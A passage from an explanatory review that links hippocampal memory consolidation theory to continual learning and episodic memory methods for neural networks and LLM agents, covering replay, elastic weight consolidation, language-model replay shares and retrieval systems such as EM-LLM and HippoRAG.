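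Zola-Morgan and Squire had found a weaker effect in monkeys, which learned which object in each of 100 pairs hid food. Monkeys with damage chose correctly a little over 60% of the time on pairs learned about a week before surgery and about 70% of the time on pairs learned 11 weeks before. Guessing would give 50%. Undamaged monkeys showed ordinary forgetting, scoring about 80% on the newer pairs and about 70% on the older ones.

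To compare these studies, McClelland and colleagues used a simple model in which every memory has a strength $S_h$ in the hippocampus and $S_c$ in the neocortex:

$$S_h(t) = S_h(0)\,e^{-D_h t}$$

$$\Delta S_c = C\,S_h(t)\,\bigl(1 - S_c(t)\bigr) - D_c\,S_c(t)$$

The hippocampal trace decays at the rate $D_h$ and the neocortical trace at the rate $D_c$. While the hippocampal trace lasts, it strengthens the neocortical trace at the consolidation rate $C$, and this strengthening slows as the neocortical trace approaches its maximum of 1. The decay rates below come from fitting the model to each experiment, and the half-lives are calculated from them.

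| Memory | $D_h$ per day | Half-life in the hippocampus | $C$ per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats: a food that another rat had eaten | 0.25 | 3 days | 0.4 |
| Rats: the box where they got shocks | 0.05 | 14 days | 0.04 |
| Monkeys: which object hides food | 0.035 | 20 days | 0.02 |
| People: television shows that ran for one season | 0.001 | 1.9 years | 0.001 |

The model has five adjustable numbers for each small set of data, so a good fit shows only that the account is possible. The human figures are the least certain because they come from depressed patients after electroconvulsive therapy, which disrupts more than the hippocampus. Depression may also have kept these patients from learning properly about the most recent shows. But studies of patients with hippocampal damage also found memory losses reaching back more than ten years.

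In the model, memories in the hippocampus decay while the neocortex is still learning them, and the brain permanently loses whatever decays before the neocortex has learned it. The neocortex gets much more practice on what many experiences have in common than on the details of a single one. This would explain why memories come closer to the gist with time.

### Replay during rest and sleep

The theory depends on the hippocampus reactivating memories when the animal is not using them. Wilson and McNaughton reported evidence for this in 1994. They recorded 50 to 100 neurons at once in the hippocampus of rats that slept, explored an environment and then slept again. Neurons that had fired together during exploration also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed, even though the rats slept in a different apparatus. The pattern was absent from the sleep before exploration, so the experience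 had probably caused it.

Most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of activity in the hippocampus that last about a tenth of a second. During a ripple, neurons that respond to successive places on a route can fire in the same order as when the rat ran it, but about 20 times faster. This brings their signals close enough together in time to strengthen the connections between them, and lets the brain repeat one event many times in a single sleep. Ripples also coincide with changes in neocortical activity, as the theory requires.

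Recordings can't show that replay is necessary for memory, so Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, interrupted the ripples. Each day, rats ran three trials in a maze in which the same arms always held chocolate cereal, then rested for an hour. In the test group, each detected ripple triggered a stimulation that cut it short. Control rats received stimulation outside the ripples. The test group performed worse in the maze, and the stimulation alone can't explain the difference because both groups received it. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning in the rat* (2010) reported a similar result.

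So ripples help rats learn, but these experiments don't show how. The interruption removed everything that happens during a ripple, including any replay of other events. The rats also still had a hippocampus when they returned to the maze, so their memory may have been poor either because too little had reached the neocortex or because ripples normally stabilise the record in the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues treat transfer to the neocortex and stabilisation in the hippocampus as separate processes, and suggest that some apparent transfer after one night's sleep may only reflect a stronger hippocampal record.

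The source of the old material for interleaving is also unclear. The hippocampus could replay other recent events that it still stores, or only those related to the new one. It may no longer hold any record of older knowledge. In that case, the neocortex might generate activity that fits the knowledge it already stores, and this activity could take the place of the old facts about robins.

### The 2016 revision: valuable events and familiar frameworks

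In the original theory, replay mainly repeated experiences so that the neocortex could learn from them. Kumaran and colleagues propose that replay also changes how much each experience counts. A child who has met many friendly dogs may one day meet an aggressive one. If the brain gave every encounter equal weight, this one would hardly change what the child expects of dogs. The hippocampus can mark such an event as important and replay it more often, so that the neocortex learns more from it. Some evidence for this idea comes from rats, whose replay favours routes to places where they found a reward. The same mechanism could also do harm. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder, a terrible experience may reactivate so often that it dominates memory.

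They also accept that the hippocampus can do some generalising. People who see object A with B, and later B with C, can often infer within the same session that A and C are connected. The neocortex learns slowly and could hardly have learned this in time. In an earlier model by Kumaran and McClelland, the hippocampus stores A–B and B–C as separate records and works out the link during recall. Seeing A and C together partly activates both records, which both activate B. B then activates both records further, until they are active together.

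The most serious challenge to the theory was evidence that the neocortex can learn quickly. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, trained rats to find food in a square arena. The food a rat tasted in the start box, such as banana or bacon, indicated where to dig. The rats took about a month to learn six pairs of tastes and places, but then learned two new pairs in the same arena from a single trial each. Two days later the experimenters destroyed most of the hippocampus in ten of the rats. These rats still remembered the new pairs about as well as eight rats that had sham surgery.

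The rats with hippocampal damage could not learn any more pairs, so they had needed the hippocampus to learn the earlier ones. They had needed it for more than 3 hours after learning, since rats that had surgery at 3 hours chose at random, but for less than 48 hours. The theory had led researchers to expect that rats would need it for weeks.

Tse and colleagues attribute the speed to a schema, a framework of knowledge that the new pairs fitted into. In another experiment, nine rats trained in two rooms. Each flavour kept its place in one room, while the experimenters moved the flavours every two sessions in the other. The rats became familiar with both rooms but learned new pairs from one trial only in the consistent room, so familiarity with a room and its procedure was not enough for learning this fast. A follow-up study, *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*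 (2011), found that learning new pairs switched on genes associated with changes in connections in part of the prefrontal cortex, and that drugs targeting this area could prevent the learning. It concluded that the results challenge the idea of distinct fast and slow systems.

Kumaran and colleagues replied that the original simulations had tested only a fact that contradicted what the network had already learned. McClelland had since taken a trained network of the same kind and taught it about an unfamiliar bird that could fly. The network learned this quickly and without damage to its older knowledge. When the new bird swam and couldn't fly, learning was slow again and needed interleaving. The learning rate was the same in both cases, but the consistent facts produced larger changes in the connections. The network already linked its pattern for birds with flying, so it mostly had to connect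 the new animal to that pattern.

This revision preserves the theory but weakens its claim that the neocortex learns slowly. In the revised version, the speed of learning depends on what the neocortex already knows, and the warning about rapid learning applies only to information that conflicts with existing knowledge.

### When consolidation should stop

In the penguin simulation, every fact was true and worth learning, but real experiences also contain coincidences. The coding agent's logs might each record who was on call. If the same person happened to be on call for all three failures, an agent that learned the logs perfectly would expect a locked database on that person's next shift. Statisticians call this overfitting. Sun, Advani and colleagues argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (2023) that the brain should avoid overfitting by consolidating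 only what helps it predict new experiences.

Their model has three parts. The teacher stands for the environment and produces experiences, each with an input $x$ and an outcome $y$:

$$y = \bar{w}\cdot x + \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is a fixed rule, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that no rule can predict. The notebook, which stands for the hippocampus, stores each experience, including its noise, after one exposure, under a random sparse pattern. The student, which stands for the neocortex, starts untrained and adjusts its weights in small steps while the notebook replays stored experiences at random.

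The signal-to-noise ratio determines how predictable the environment is. It is the variance of the predictable part divided by the variance of the noise. The rule accounts for 80% of the variation in outcomes at a ratio of 4, and less than 5% at a ratio of 0.05. In the main simulations, the student had 100 weights and the notebook held 100 experiences.

Without noise, more replay always helped, and the student came to reproduce every stored experience and kept getting better at predicting new ones. At a ratio of 4, its predictions of new experiences improved at first and then got worse because it had begun to learn the noise, although its memory of the old ones kept improving. When noise dominated, almost any replay could make its predictions worse. The risk was greatest when there were about as many stored experiences as weights, because the student could then just about fit every experience,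 but often only by changing its weights drastically.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose that replay should stop training the student once further training would harm its predictions. The notebook still holds the details. A learner can estimate its future errors by keeping a small share of its memories, perhaps a tenth, out of training and testing itself on them. Training should stop when the error on these memories starts to rise. The student's initial speed of learning is another clue, since it learns predictable material faster. Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain sets memories aside in this way, and they don't identify the mechanism it would use instead.

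In one of their examples, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. She can learn that birds fly and that fresh strawberries taste sweet. Her father's shirt was the colour of the strawberries, but that predicts nothing, so it should remain in the hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. A fact can be predictable without being logical. Nothing about the word "Paris" implies that it is the capital of France, but the fact is the same every time she meets it, so it should consolidate fully. Predictability also differs from frequency, since an often repeated falsehood should consolidate less than a rare piece of good advice.

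The proposal would also explain why the effects of hippocampal damage differ between studies. If it is right, older memories of predictable things should survive the damage better than newer ones, while memories of unpredictable things should suffer whatever their age. The second prediction fits rival theories in which detailed memories always depend on the hippocampus. But there is no agreed way to measure how predictable the material in past experiments was, so it is easier to fit the model to existing results than to test it against them. To test it properly, researchers would need to vary predictability deliberately and then measure consolidation.

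### Design rules for a learner

Some of this applies to any system that stores knowledge in shared, adjustable connections, whether or not the brain works as CLS theory describes. Such a system should first save individual experiences elsewhere, in enough detail to tell similar ones apart. When it then trains the shared connections, it should mix the new experiences with old ones or substitutes for them. The penguin simulation and the mathematics of averaging support these rules directly.

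The speed of training should depend on how well new material fits what the learner already knows. A few examples may be enough for a fact that fits, but one that conflicts requires small steps and a lot of old material. For the coding agent, a fourth locked database would fit the existing rule. A failure in which releasing the lock corrupted the data would contradict it, and training hard on that one case might teach the agent never to release a lock.

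A learner can also replay some experiences more often than others. If it chose them only by how often they occurred, it would seldom replay a rare but serious failure, so it should also consider importance. But the weight given to importance needs a limit, or a single bad experience will distort the rest of what the learner knows.

Consolidation should be judged by how well the learner handles new cases afterward, and the learner should set aside some experiences to test this. The general part of the system should not aim for perfect recall of old cases. The original records should stay available after training.

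## Did replay and protected weights stop neural networks forgetting?

McCloskey and Cohen introduced the idea of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, with a network that lost its first list of word pairs while learning a second. They considered it a fundamental limitation of neural networks that came with the ability to generalise, according to *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017). The same networks can learn many tasks if the examples arrive mixed together (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020, *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*), so a lack of capacity was not the cause.

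Researchers therefore tried to get the benefits of mixed training when tasks arrive one after another. Some replayed old data, either stored or generated, and others protected the weights that old tasks relied on. Replay has been more successful. It is now commonly used when language models are trained further. The best-known way of protecting weights works in some tests but fails almost completely in a harder one.

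### Replay from stored examples

Buffer replay works like the interleaved training in the penguin simulation, but it keeps only a sample of the old examples. If the buffer has room for 500, the software stores the first 500 examples that arrive. After that, the $n$-th example has a $500/n$ chance of replacing a randomly chosen one in the buffer, so the 1,000th has a 50% chance of being stored and the 10,000th has a 5% chance. Under this rule, which statisticians call reservoir sampling, every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. At each training step, the software adds some stored examples to the new ones and adjusts the weights on the combined batch.

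A buffer takes up space, and privacy rules may forbid keeping old data at all. Compression reduces the space needed. *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021) describes REMIND, a system that stores the patterns that images produce inside the network instead of the images. It fits a million of these patterns into the memory that 20,000 raw images would need.

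### Networks that generate their own past

Shin and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the data instead of storing it. They argued that the hippocampus is more like this generator than a buffer, because what it replays can differ from what happened.

Their system pairs the generator with a solver, which does the actual task. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images like those of earlier tasks, and the old solver labels them. A new generator and a new solver then learn from a mix of these imitations and the real images of the new task. The new solver $S$ minimises

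$$L = r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[\ell(S(x),\,y)\bigr] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\bigl[\ell(S(x'),\,S_{\text{old}}(x'))\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error of one answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The correct answer is the label $y$ for a real image $x$, and the old solver's answer for a generated image $x'$. The number $r$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new task counts.

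Each generator learns partly from the previous one's output, so mistakes could build up, but they hardly did with handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.6% across a chain of five solvers, only the first of which saw real data. When a network learned handwritten digits and then photographed house numbers, generated images protected its ability to recognize handwritten digits as well as real images did. In another test, random noise labelled with the old solver's answers gave no protection.

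Van de Ven and colleagues found that the generated images could be few and crude. A network learning the ten digits two at a time did better with one generated image for every 128 new ones than with any method without replay. Their explanation is that keeping an ability is much easier than acquiring it. When they reset the weights before each task, the network had to relearn everything, and this amount of replay was no longer enough.

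The method failed on harder images. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network learned ten classes at a time, and the photographs it generated were so poor that replaying them was worse than doing nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues got better results through several changes, including having the network regenerate its own internal patterns instead of pixels. When they also added a method for protecting weights, the network reached about 34% accuracy in choosing among all 100 classes. That was the best result they knew of without stored data, but well below what the network achieved when it trained on all the classes together.

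### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known way of protecting weights imitates synaptic consolidation, the stabilising of connections between nerve cells. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the fact that many combinations of weights solve the same task. A solution to a new task B therefore probably exists close to the solution that the network found for an old task A. To keep the network nearby, they attach something like a spring to each weight and minimise

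$$E_{\text{total}} = E_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

$E_B$ is the error on the new task, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A. The number $\lambda$ sets how much task A matters overall. $F_i$, the stiffness of the spring, estimates how sharply the error on task A rises when weight $i$ moves, and is derived from the Fisher information.

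Suppose the software team's model has only two weights, and both equal 1 after it has learned deployments. Deployments depend heavily on the first weight ($F_1 = 10$) and barely on the second ($F_2 = 0.1$). The model must now learn database migrations, which require the weights to add up to 4. The migration error is $(w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2$, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Springs | Final weights | Estimated rise in deployment error | Remaining migration error |
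|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 and 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal, both with the average stiffness of 5.05 | 1.44 and 1.44 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.02 and 2.89 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty for moving weights from their old values, training on migrations moves both weights equally and ruins the model's performance on deployments. An equal penalty on both weights limits the damage but also keeps the model from learning migrations properly. Elastic weight consolidation leaves the first weight almost unchanged and learns migrations mainly by changing the second.

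Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network. Each task used the same images of digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Protecting all weights equally left too little room for new tasks, whereas elastic weight consolidation learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on ten Atari games, scoring each game up to a maximum of one point for human-level play. Agents using elastic weight consolidation learned to play several games, while the total score without it stayed below one. The agents also replayed recent experience from a separate buffer for each game, so weight protection was not their only form of memory.

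### Telling old and new classes apart

Elastic weight consolidation can score very well or very badly depending on how the network is tested. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which a network learns in turn. In the task-incremental version, the tester reveals which pair each test image belongs to, so the network only has to choose between two digits, such as 4 and 5. In the class-incremental version, it must choose among all ten. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) reports that elastic weight consolidation scores 98.6% on the task-incremental version and 19.8% on the class-incremental version, which is about what a network would score if it recognised only the last pair.

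Protecting weights can preserve what the network uses to tell 0 from 1. But the network is never trained on 0 and 8 in the same task, so it has no chance to learn to tell them apart. Replay trains it on both together, and van de Ven and colleagues suggest that some form of replay may be necessary for this kind of learning. Tests with shuffled pixels don't reveal the problem because every task contains all ten digits. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that protecting weights greatly reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, while slightly impairing new learning.

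A working agent usually faces the harder situation. When a deployment fails, nobody tells the coding agent whether the failure belongs with the locked databases or the slow networks, even if it learned about the two problems in different months.

### Sleep-style training

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, gave networks a sleep phase after each task. During this phase, the network receives noise instead of old examples, with each pixel lighting up about as often as it did in past training images. Its artificial neurons either fire or stay silent. A connection gets stronger when the sending neuron fires and the receiving neuron then fires too, and weaker when the receiving neuron fires although the sending one was silent. The network gets no feedback on whether its answers are right.

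The table gives accuracy in percent for networks that learned two classes at a time and then had to choose among all ten. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 19.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 20.4 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 77.0 | 58.4 | 34.2 |
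| Sleep | 48.5 | 41.7 | 44.6 |
| Replay of 0.75% of old data | 79.9 | 55.2 | 39.4 |
| Replay and sleep | 86.5 | 67.8 | 58.2 |
| All tasks together | 98.0 | 87.9 | 72.4 |

Sleep more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary sequential training. It used no old examples, so the weights must still have contained traces of the tasks the network seemed to have forgotten. Recovering those traces can lower accuracy on newer tasks. A network trained on one half of a set of bird species and then the other scored 5% on the older half and 95% on the newer half without sleep, and 63% and 45% with it.

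A very small buffer still did better than sleep on two of the three datasets, and combining them did best on all three. Orthogonal weight modification, which allows only the changes that interfere least with old tasks, also did far better than elastic weight consolidation. So not every method of protecting weights fails the class-incremental test.

*Wake-Sleep Consolidated Learning* (Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues, 2024) copied the stages of sleep more closely. While awake, the network trains briefly on the new task, selects which layers to freeze, and stores 5,000 examples in a short-term buffer. In a stage named after non-REM sleep, it trains on these examples and on a small long-term buffer from earlier tasks. In a stage named after REM sleep, it "dreams". The paper tested this routine by adding it to ER-ACE, an existing replay method, with 200 images in the long-term buffer. Accuracy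 rose from 60.0% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10, from 27.8% to 35.7% on half of the larger Tiny-ImageNet set, and from 9.4% to 12.5% on 100 kinds of animals.

The dreams are real, labelled photographs of other classes, which the network without sleep was never trained on. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sleep routine without dreams scored 27.6%, no better than ER-ACE alone, so the improvement there depended on the extra training data. Sorrenti and colleagues got similar results when a generator produced the dreams, but they had trained that generator on the same photographs.

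### Retraining from the buffer

Prabhu and colleagues suspected that the clever designs of many continual learning methods contributed little to their performance. Their own method, GDumb, fills a buffer with equal numbers of examples from each class. When a new class appears, it makes room by deleting random examples from whichever class has the most. To make predictions, it trains a network from scratch on only the examples in the buffer.

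GDumb beat most of the methods it was compared with, in tests that those methods' inventors had chosen. On CIFAR-10, with one pass through the data and 1,000 stored images, it scored 61.3%. Plain buffer replay scored 41.3% and the best competitor 49.3%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory, which uses stored examples to block harmful updates, scored 17.5%. Generative replay scored 15.3%, although its generator used about eleven times as much memory as the stored images.

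The result does not hold everywhere. When methods could go through each task's data repeatedly, and CIFAR-100 was split into 20 small tasks, GDumb averaged 45.2% and the best method 63.8%. In experiments by Sorrenti and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, plain replay scored 48.8% and GDumb 33.8%. Plain replay learns from every example, including those it doesn't store, while GDumb learns only from the stored ones. GDumb is more useful as a check on other methods than as a way to learn. If a method can't beat a network trained from scratch on a thousand images, its results don't show that it accumulates knowledge.

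Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues later applied a similar check to methods that learn from a single pass through the data. They put images through a fixed random transformation, chosen before any data arrived, and trained only a simple classifier on the result. These random features were better than those deep networks learned continually.

### How much replay language models need

Replay suits language models better than it suited small image classifiers, because disk storage is cheap and developers often have the original training text or something like it. In continued pretraining, where they train a finished model on a large body of new text, they mainly have to decide how much old text to mix in.

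In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each, and added Arabic and Japanese in some runs. If a quarter of each batch is old text, the model needs a third more computation to get through the same amount of new text than it would without replay. If half is old, it needs twice as much. They found that replaying 25% was a better use of computation than making the model larger, but that going up to 50% was not. Some developers still replay 50%. For a model that summarises phone calls, *DACP* (2025) mixed 25 billion tokens of general text similar to the old training data with 25 billion tokens from the new domain. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*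 (2026) observes that small shares of old text also help.

Replaying a fixed share of old text gives as much training to knowledge the model is retaining as to knowledge it is losing. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores old and new texts and fills each batch with the highest-scoring ones. A new text scores highly if the model predicts it much worse than a specialist model does, and an old text scores highly if the model predicts it worse than it did before the new training. At the start the model had forgotten nothing, so it trained almost entirely on new text. Towards the end, old text made up 19–32% of the batches, and most of the added replay went to the kinds of knowledge the model was forgetting fastest.

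The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights that was trained further on German. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better in every column.

| Replay | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in test scores, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Fixed at 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| On demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

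Even a fixed replay share of 17% limited the rise in general loss to 0.035, less than a tenth of the rise without replay. With replay on demand, the model learned German slightly better than with a fixed 32% share, but its test scores fell more. The on-demand method saves developers from trying several shares, but they have to train the specialist model and score about twice as many texts as they use.

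A language model can write a substitute for its earlier training text if that text is unavailable. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave models only the marker that begins a text and let them write freely. They then trained the models on new material and penalised any change in the models' predictions on this generated text. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights, this method penalises only changes to the outputs. A version of Llama with a billion weights learned to write code in Verilog, a language for designing chips, while scoring almost as well as before on tests of general knowledge. Generative replay had failed on photographs, but it works for language models, whose main skill is generating text.

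Marek and colleagues tried replaying another model's training text instead of the model's own samples. Keeping the model's predictions steady on that text worked just as well, but ordinary training on it caused more forgetting than no replay. Thede and colleagues also used ordinary training on substitute text, for the Qwen models, and it helped. The two experiments differ in model size, data and task, so it's unclear when substitute text is safe to use.

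Replay also allowed Marek and colleagues to train in large steps without much forgetting, where CLS theory would recommend small ones. But replay could not make up for a lack of capacity. They trained a tiny model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, until it was nearly at capacity. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty. The same kind of model trained on only 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, and these models may have the least capacity left for new knowledge.

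The coding agent avoids this forgetting as long as it only writes notes, because notes don't overwrite weights. But it can still lose track of old notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes "functional forgetting", in which an old entry remains in the store but ranks so low in searches that the agent never reads it.

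## How can an agent store and recall single experiences?

Disk space is cheap, so an agent can log everything it does. Finding the right part of the log months later, with enough context to be useful, is harder. In CLS theory, the hippocampus does this job, and researchers have copied several of its functions for language models. Some of the resulting systems beat plain vector search by a wide margin, but most of the improvement comes from better search, which would help just as much with finding facts in an encyclopedia.

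### Five requirements

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents*, list five properties that together distinguish episodic memory from other kinds of memory. Three concern how it works: it lasts, the agent can reason explicitly about its contents, and it can form after a single exposure. The other two concern what it holds: the details of a particular event, and the event's context, such as when, where and why it happened. Semantic memory has only the first two properties, and working memory has all except the first.

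No method that they reviewed has all five:

| Method | Long-term | Explicit | Single exposure | Specific to one event | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or compressed context | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vector search | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Search in a graph of linked entries | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a small set of weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

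The coding agent's store of notes meets the first two requirements, because Monday's note outlasts the session and the agent can reason about it. The software also needs only one failure to write a note, but Pink and colleagues mark learning from a single exposure as unclear because researchers seldom test whether an agent can later use something it met only once. Keeping events apart is harder because two similar failures produce similar vectors, so a search for one may return the other. Pattern separation in the hippocampus would make the two memories less alike.

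A plain vector store most clearly lacks context, because it holds pieces of text with little information about where each came from. Han and colleagues suggest saving the time, source and scope of each entry, which can supply some of this context. They attribute many memory failures to storing events, facts and procedures together in one undivided store.

The five properties also help interpret benchmark results. A method's gains are specific to episodic memory if they depend on keeping single events apart, or on knowing when, where or in what order things happened. If the method would find encyclopedia articles equally well, its gains come from better search.

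### Cutting a log into events

A log is one long stream of text, so software that stores episodes must decide where each one ends. People tend to perceive a new event when something unexpected happens. EM-LLM, the system described in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024), also uses surprise to divide episodes.

As a language model reads, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The less likely the token that actually follows, the greater the surprise. EM-LLM starts a new event at token $x_t$ if

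$$-\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) > \mu + \gamma\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of surprise over recent tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the system is. If the average is 2, the standard deviation is 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, the threshold is 3.5, so a token starts a new event if the model gave it a probability below about 3%. In Monday's log, a long run of "test passed" lines is easy to predict, but the first words of the database error are not, so EM-LLM would probably begin a new event there. It can then shift each boundary so that tokens within an event are more like one another and less like those in neighbouring events.

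EM-LLM stores the model's key-value cache for each event instead of the event's text. When the model needs old information, each of its layers searches separately for the events most similar to what it is processing. The system can also fetch the events just before and after these. This imitates human recall, in which remembering one item from a list tends to bring back the items next to it.

The fairest baseline is InfLLM, which retrieves from the cache in much the same way but cuts the text into blocks of fixed size. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, the best of several EM-LLM variants for each language model had an average score 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than InfLLM's. The gain was much larger on one task, finding a particular passage, where accuracy with the model Mistral rose from 64% to 84%.

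EM-LLM had a much larger lead over vector search, averaging 51.6 against 36.4 with Llama 3.1 as the language model. But InfLLM scored 51.1 with the same model, so cutting the text at surprising moments added only about half a point. More than four fifths of the 15-point lead came from four tasks in which the model had to imitate examples or complete code. Llama also did badly on those four with the whole text in its context window, so missing information can't have been the main problem. On the six question-answering tasks, vector search averaged 41.6 and EM-LLM 41.3. Fountas and colleagues credit the lead to the separate search in each layer, which doesn't depend on dividing the text into events.

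They also compared EM-LLM's boundaries with those people perceived in three podcasts. Boundaries based on surprise were closer to the human ones than evenly spaced boundaries were. However, the researchers chose their distance measure partly because more common measures showed very little difference between the methods.

For a model with 32 layers, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 488 gigabytes, while the text itself would fit into a few megabytes. EM-LLM can move most of the cache to disk, but Pink and colleagues doubt that keeping it for an agent's entire history is practical.

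### An index of linked entities

In Teyler and Discenna's hippocampal indexing theory, the neocortex holds the contents of memories and the hippocampus holds an index that links them. Part of an experience can bring back the whole through pattern completion in this index. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a search system based on this idea.

To build the index, a language model reads each passage and extracts short statements that link two things, such as "cleanup script – writes to – test database". The things become nodes in a graph, and the statements become links between them. An embedding model adds links between names that probably mean the same thing. To find passages relevant to a question, the language model picks out the names in the question, and the software looks for passages about things that are well connected to all of those names.

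Suppose the software team asks which script affects both billing and the test database. The agent's store contains four notes:

1. Every billing release runs the cleanup script.
2. The cleanup script writes to the test database.
3. Every billing release runs the invoice script.
4. The seed script writes to the test database.

Vector search compares each note separately with the question. Notes 1 and 3 resemble the question about equally, and so do notes 2 and 4, so similarity doesn't show that the answer is in the first two notes. In the graph, the five names form a chain: invoice script, billing, cleanup script, test database, seed script.

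HippoRAG ranks the nodes by personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes it as a random walk with regular restarts. At each step, the walk has a 50% chance of jumping back to one of the two names in the question, chosen at random. Otherwise it follows a random link from the current node. A node's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

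The chain is symmetrical, so billing and the test database get the same score, $q$. Each has two links and sends a quarter of its score along each, because the walker jumps back half the time. The cleanup script receives a quarter of $q$ from both sides, which makes $q/2$. The other two scripts receive only $q/4$ each. Billing itself gets 1/4 from the jumps, plus whatever returns from its two neighbours:

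$$q = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{q}{2} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{q}{4}$$

This gives $q = 1/3$. The cleanup script scores 1/6, and the invoice and seed scripts score 1/12 each. A note's score is the sum of the scores of the names it contains, so notes 1 and 2 get 0.50 and notes 3 and 4 get 0.42. The two notes that answer the question rank first, although neither mentions both billing and the test database.

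Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on questions that require facts from several passages. The table shows the percentage of needed passages that appeared in the first five results. ColBERTv2 is an embedding-based search method, and IRCoT lets a language model search repeatedly and reason about the results between searches.

| Search method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
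| ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| HippoRAG without PageRank | 41.0 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| IRCoT with ColBERTv2 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG | 57.6 | 93.9 | 83.0 |

Without the random walk, HippoRAG does worse than ColBERTv2 on all three sets. With it, the only large gain is on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions are mostly about named people and things and therefore suit such an index. Repeated search does better than HippoRAG alone on the other two sets, so an agent that can search several times may find many of these connections without such an index. However, repeated search costs 10 to 30 times as much per question as HippoRAG and takes 6 to 13 times as long.

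Within a year, *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared HippoRAG and similar systems with the best embedding models then available. All of these systems did worse than plain search with the strongest embedding model on simple questions, questions that combine passages and questions about long stories. The first HippoRAG reduced each passage and each question to names, which lost too much of their context.

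HippoRAG 2 therefore adds the passages to the graph as nodes. It compares the whole question with the extracted statements instead of looking only for names. A language model then discards irrelevant statements, a step the researchers liken to recognition in human memory. On questions that require combining passages, this version beat plain search with the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 by about 7 points on average, and it did no worse on the other two kinds of question.

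Both versions show that a graph can improve search. But the index doesn't record when events happened or in what order, and the tests use passages of text rather than an agent's own experiences. The graph could help the coding agent on Thursday if the new error message and Monday's log both mentioned the test database. If no shared name linked them, directly or indirectly, the walk would not reach Monday's log from the error message.

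### Writing to a memory matrix

Larimar, a system by Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), stores new information in a grid of numbers attached to a language model. Like the hippocampus, it can learn from one exposure, and it does so without changing the slow learner, which here is the model's weights. An encoder turns a text into a vector, and the system uses this vector to compute an address that determines how strongly to use each row of the grid.

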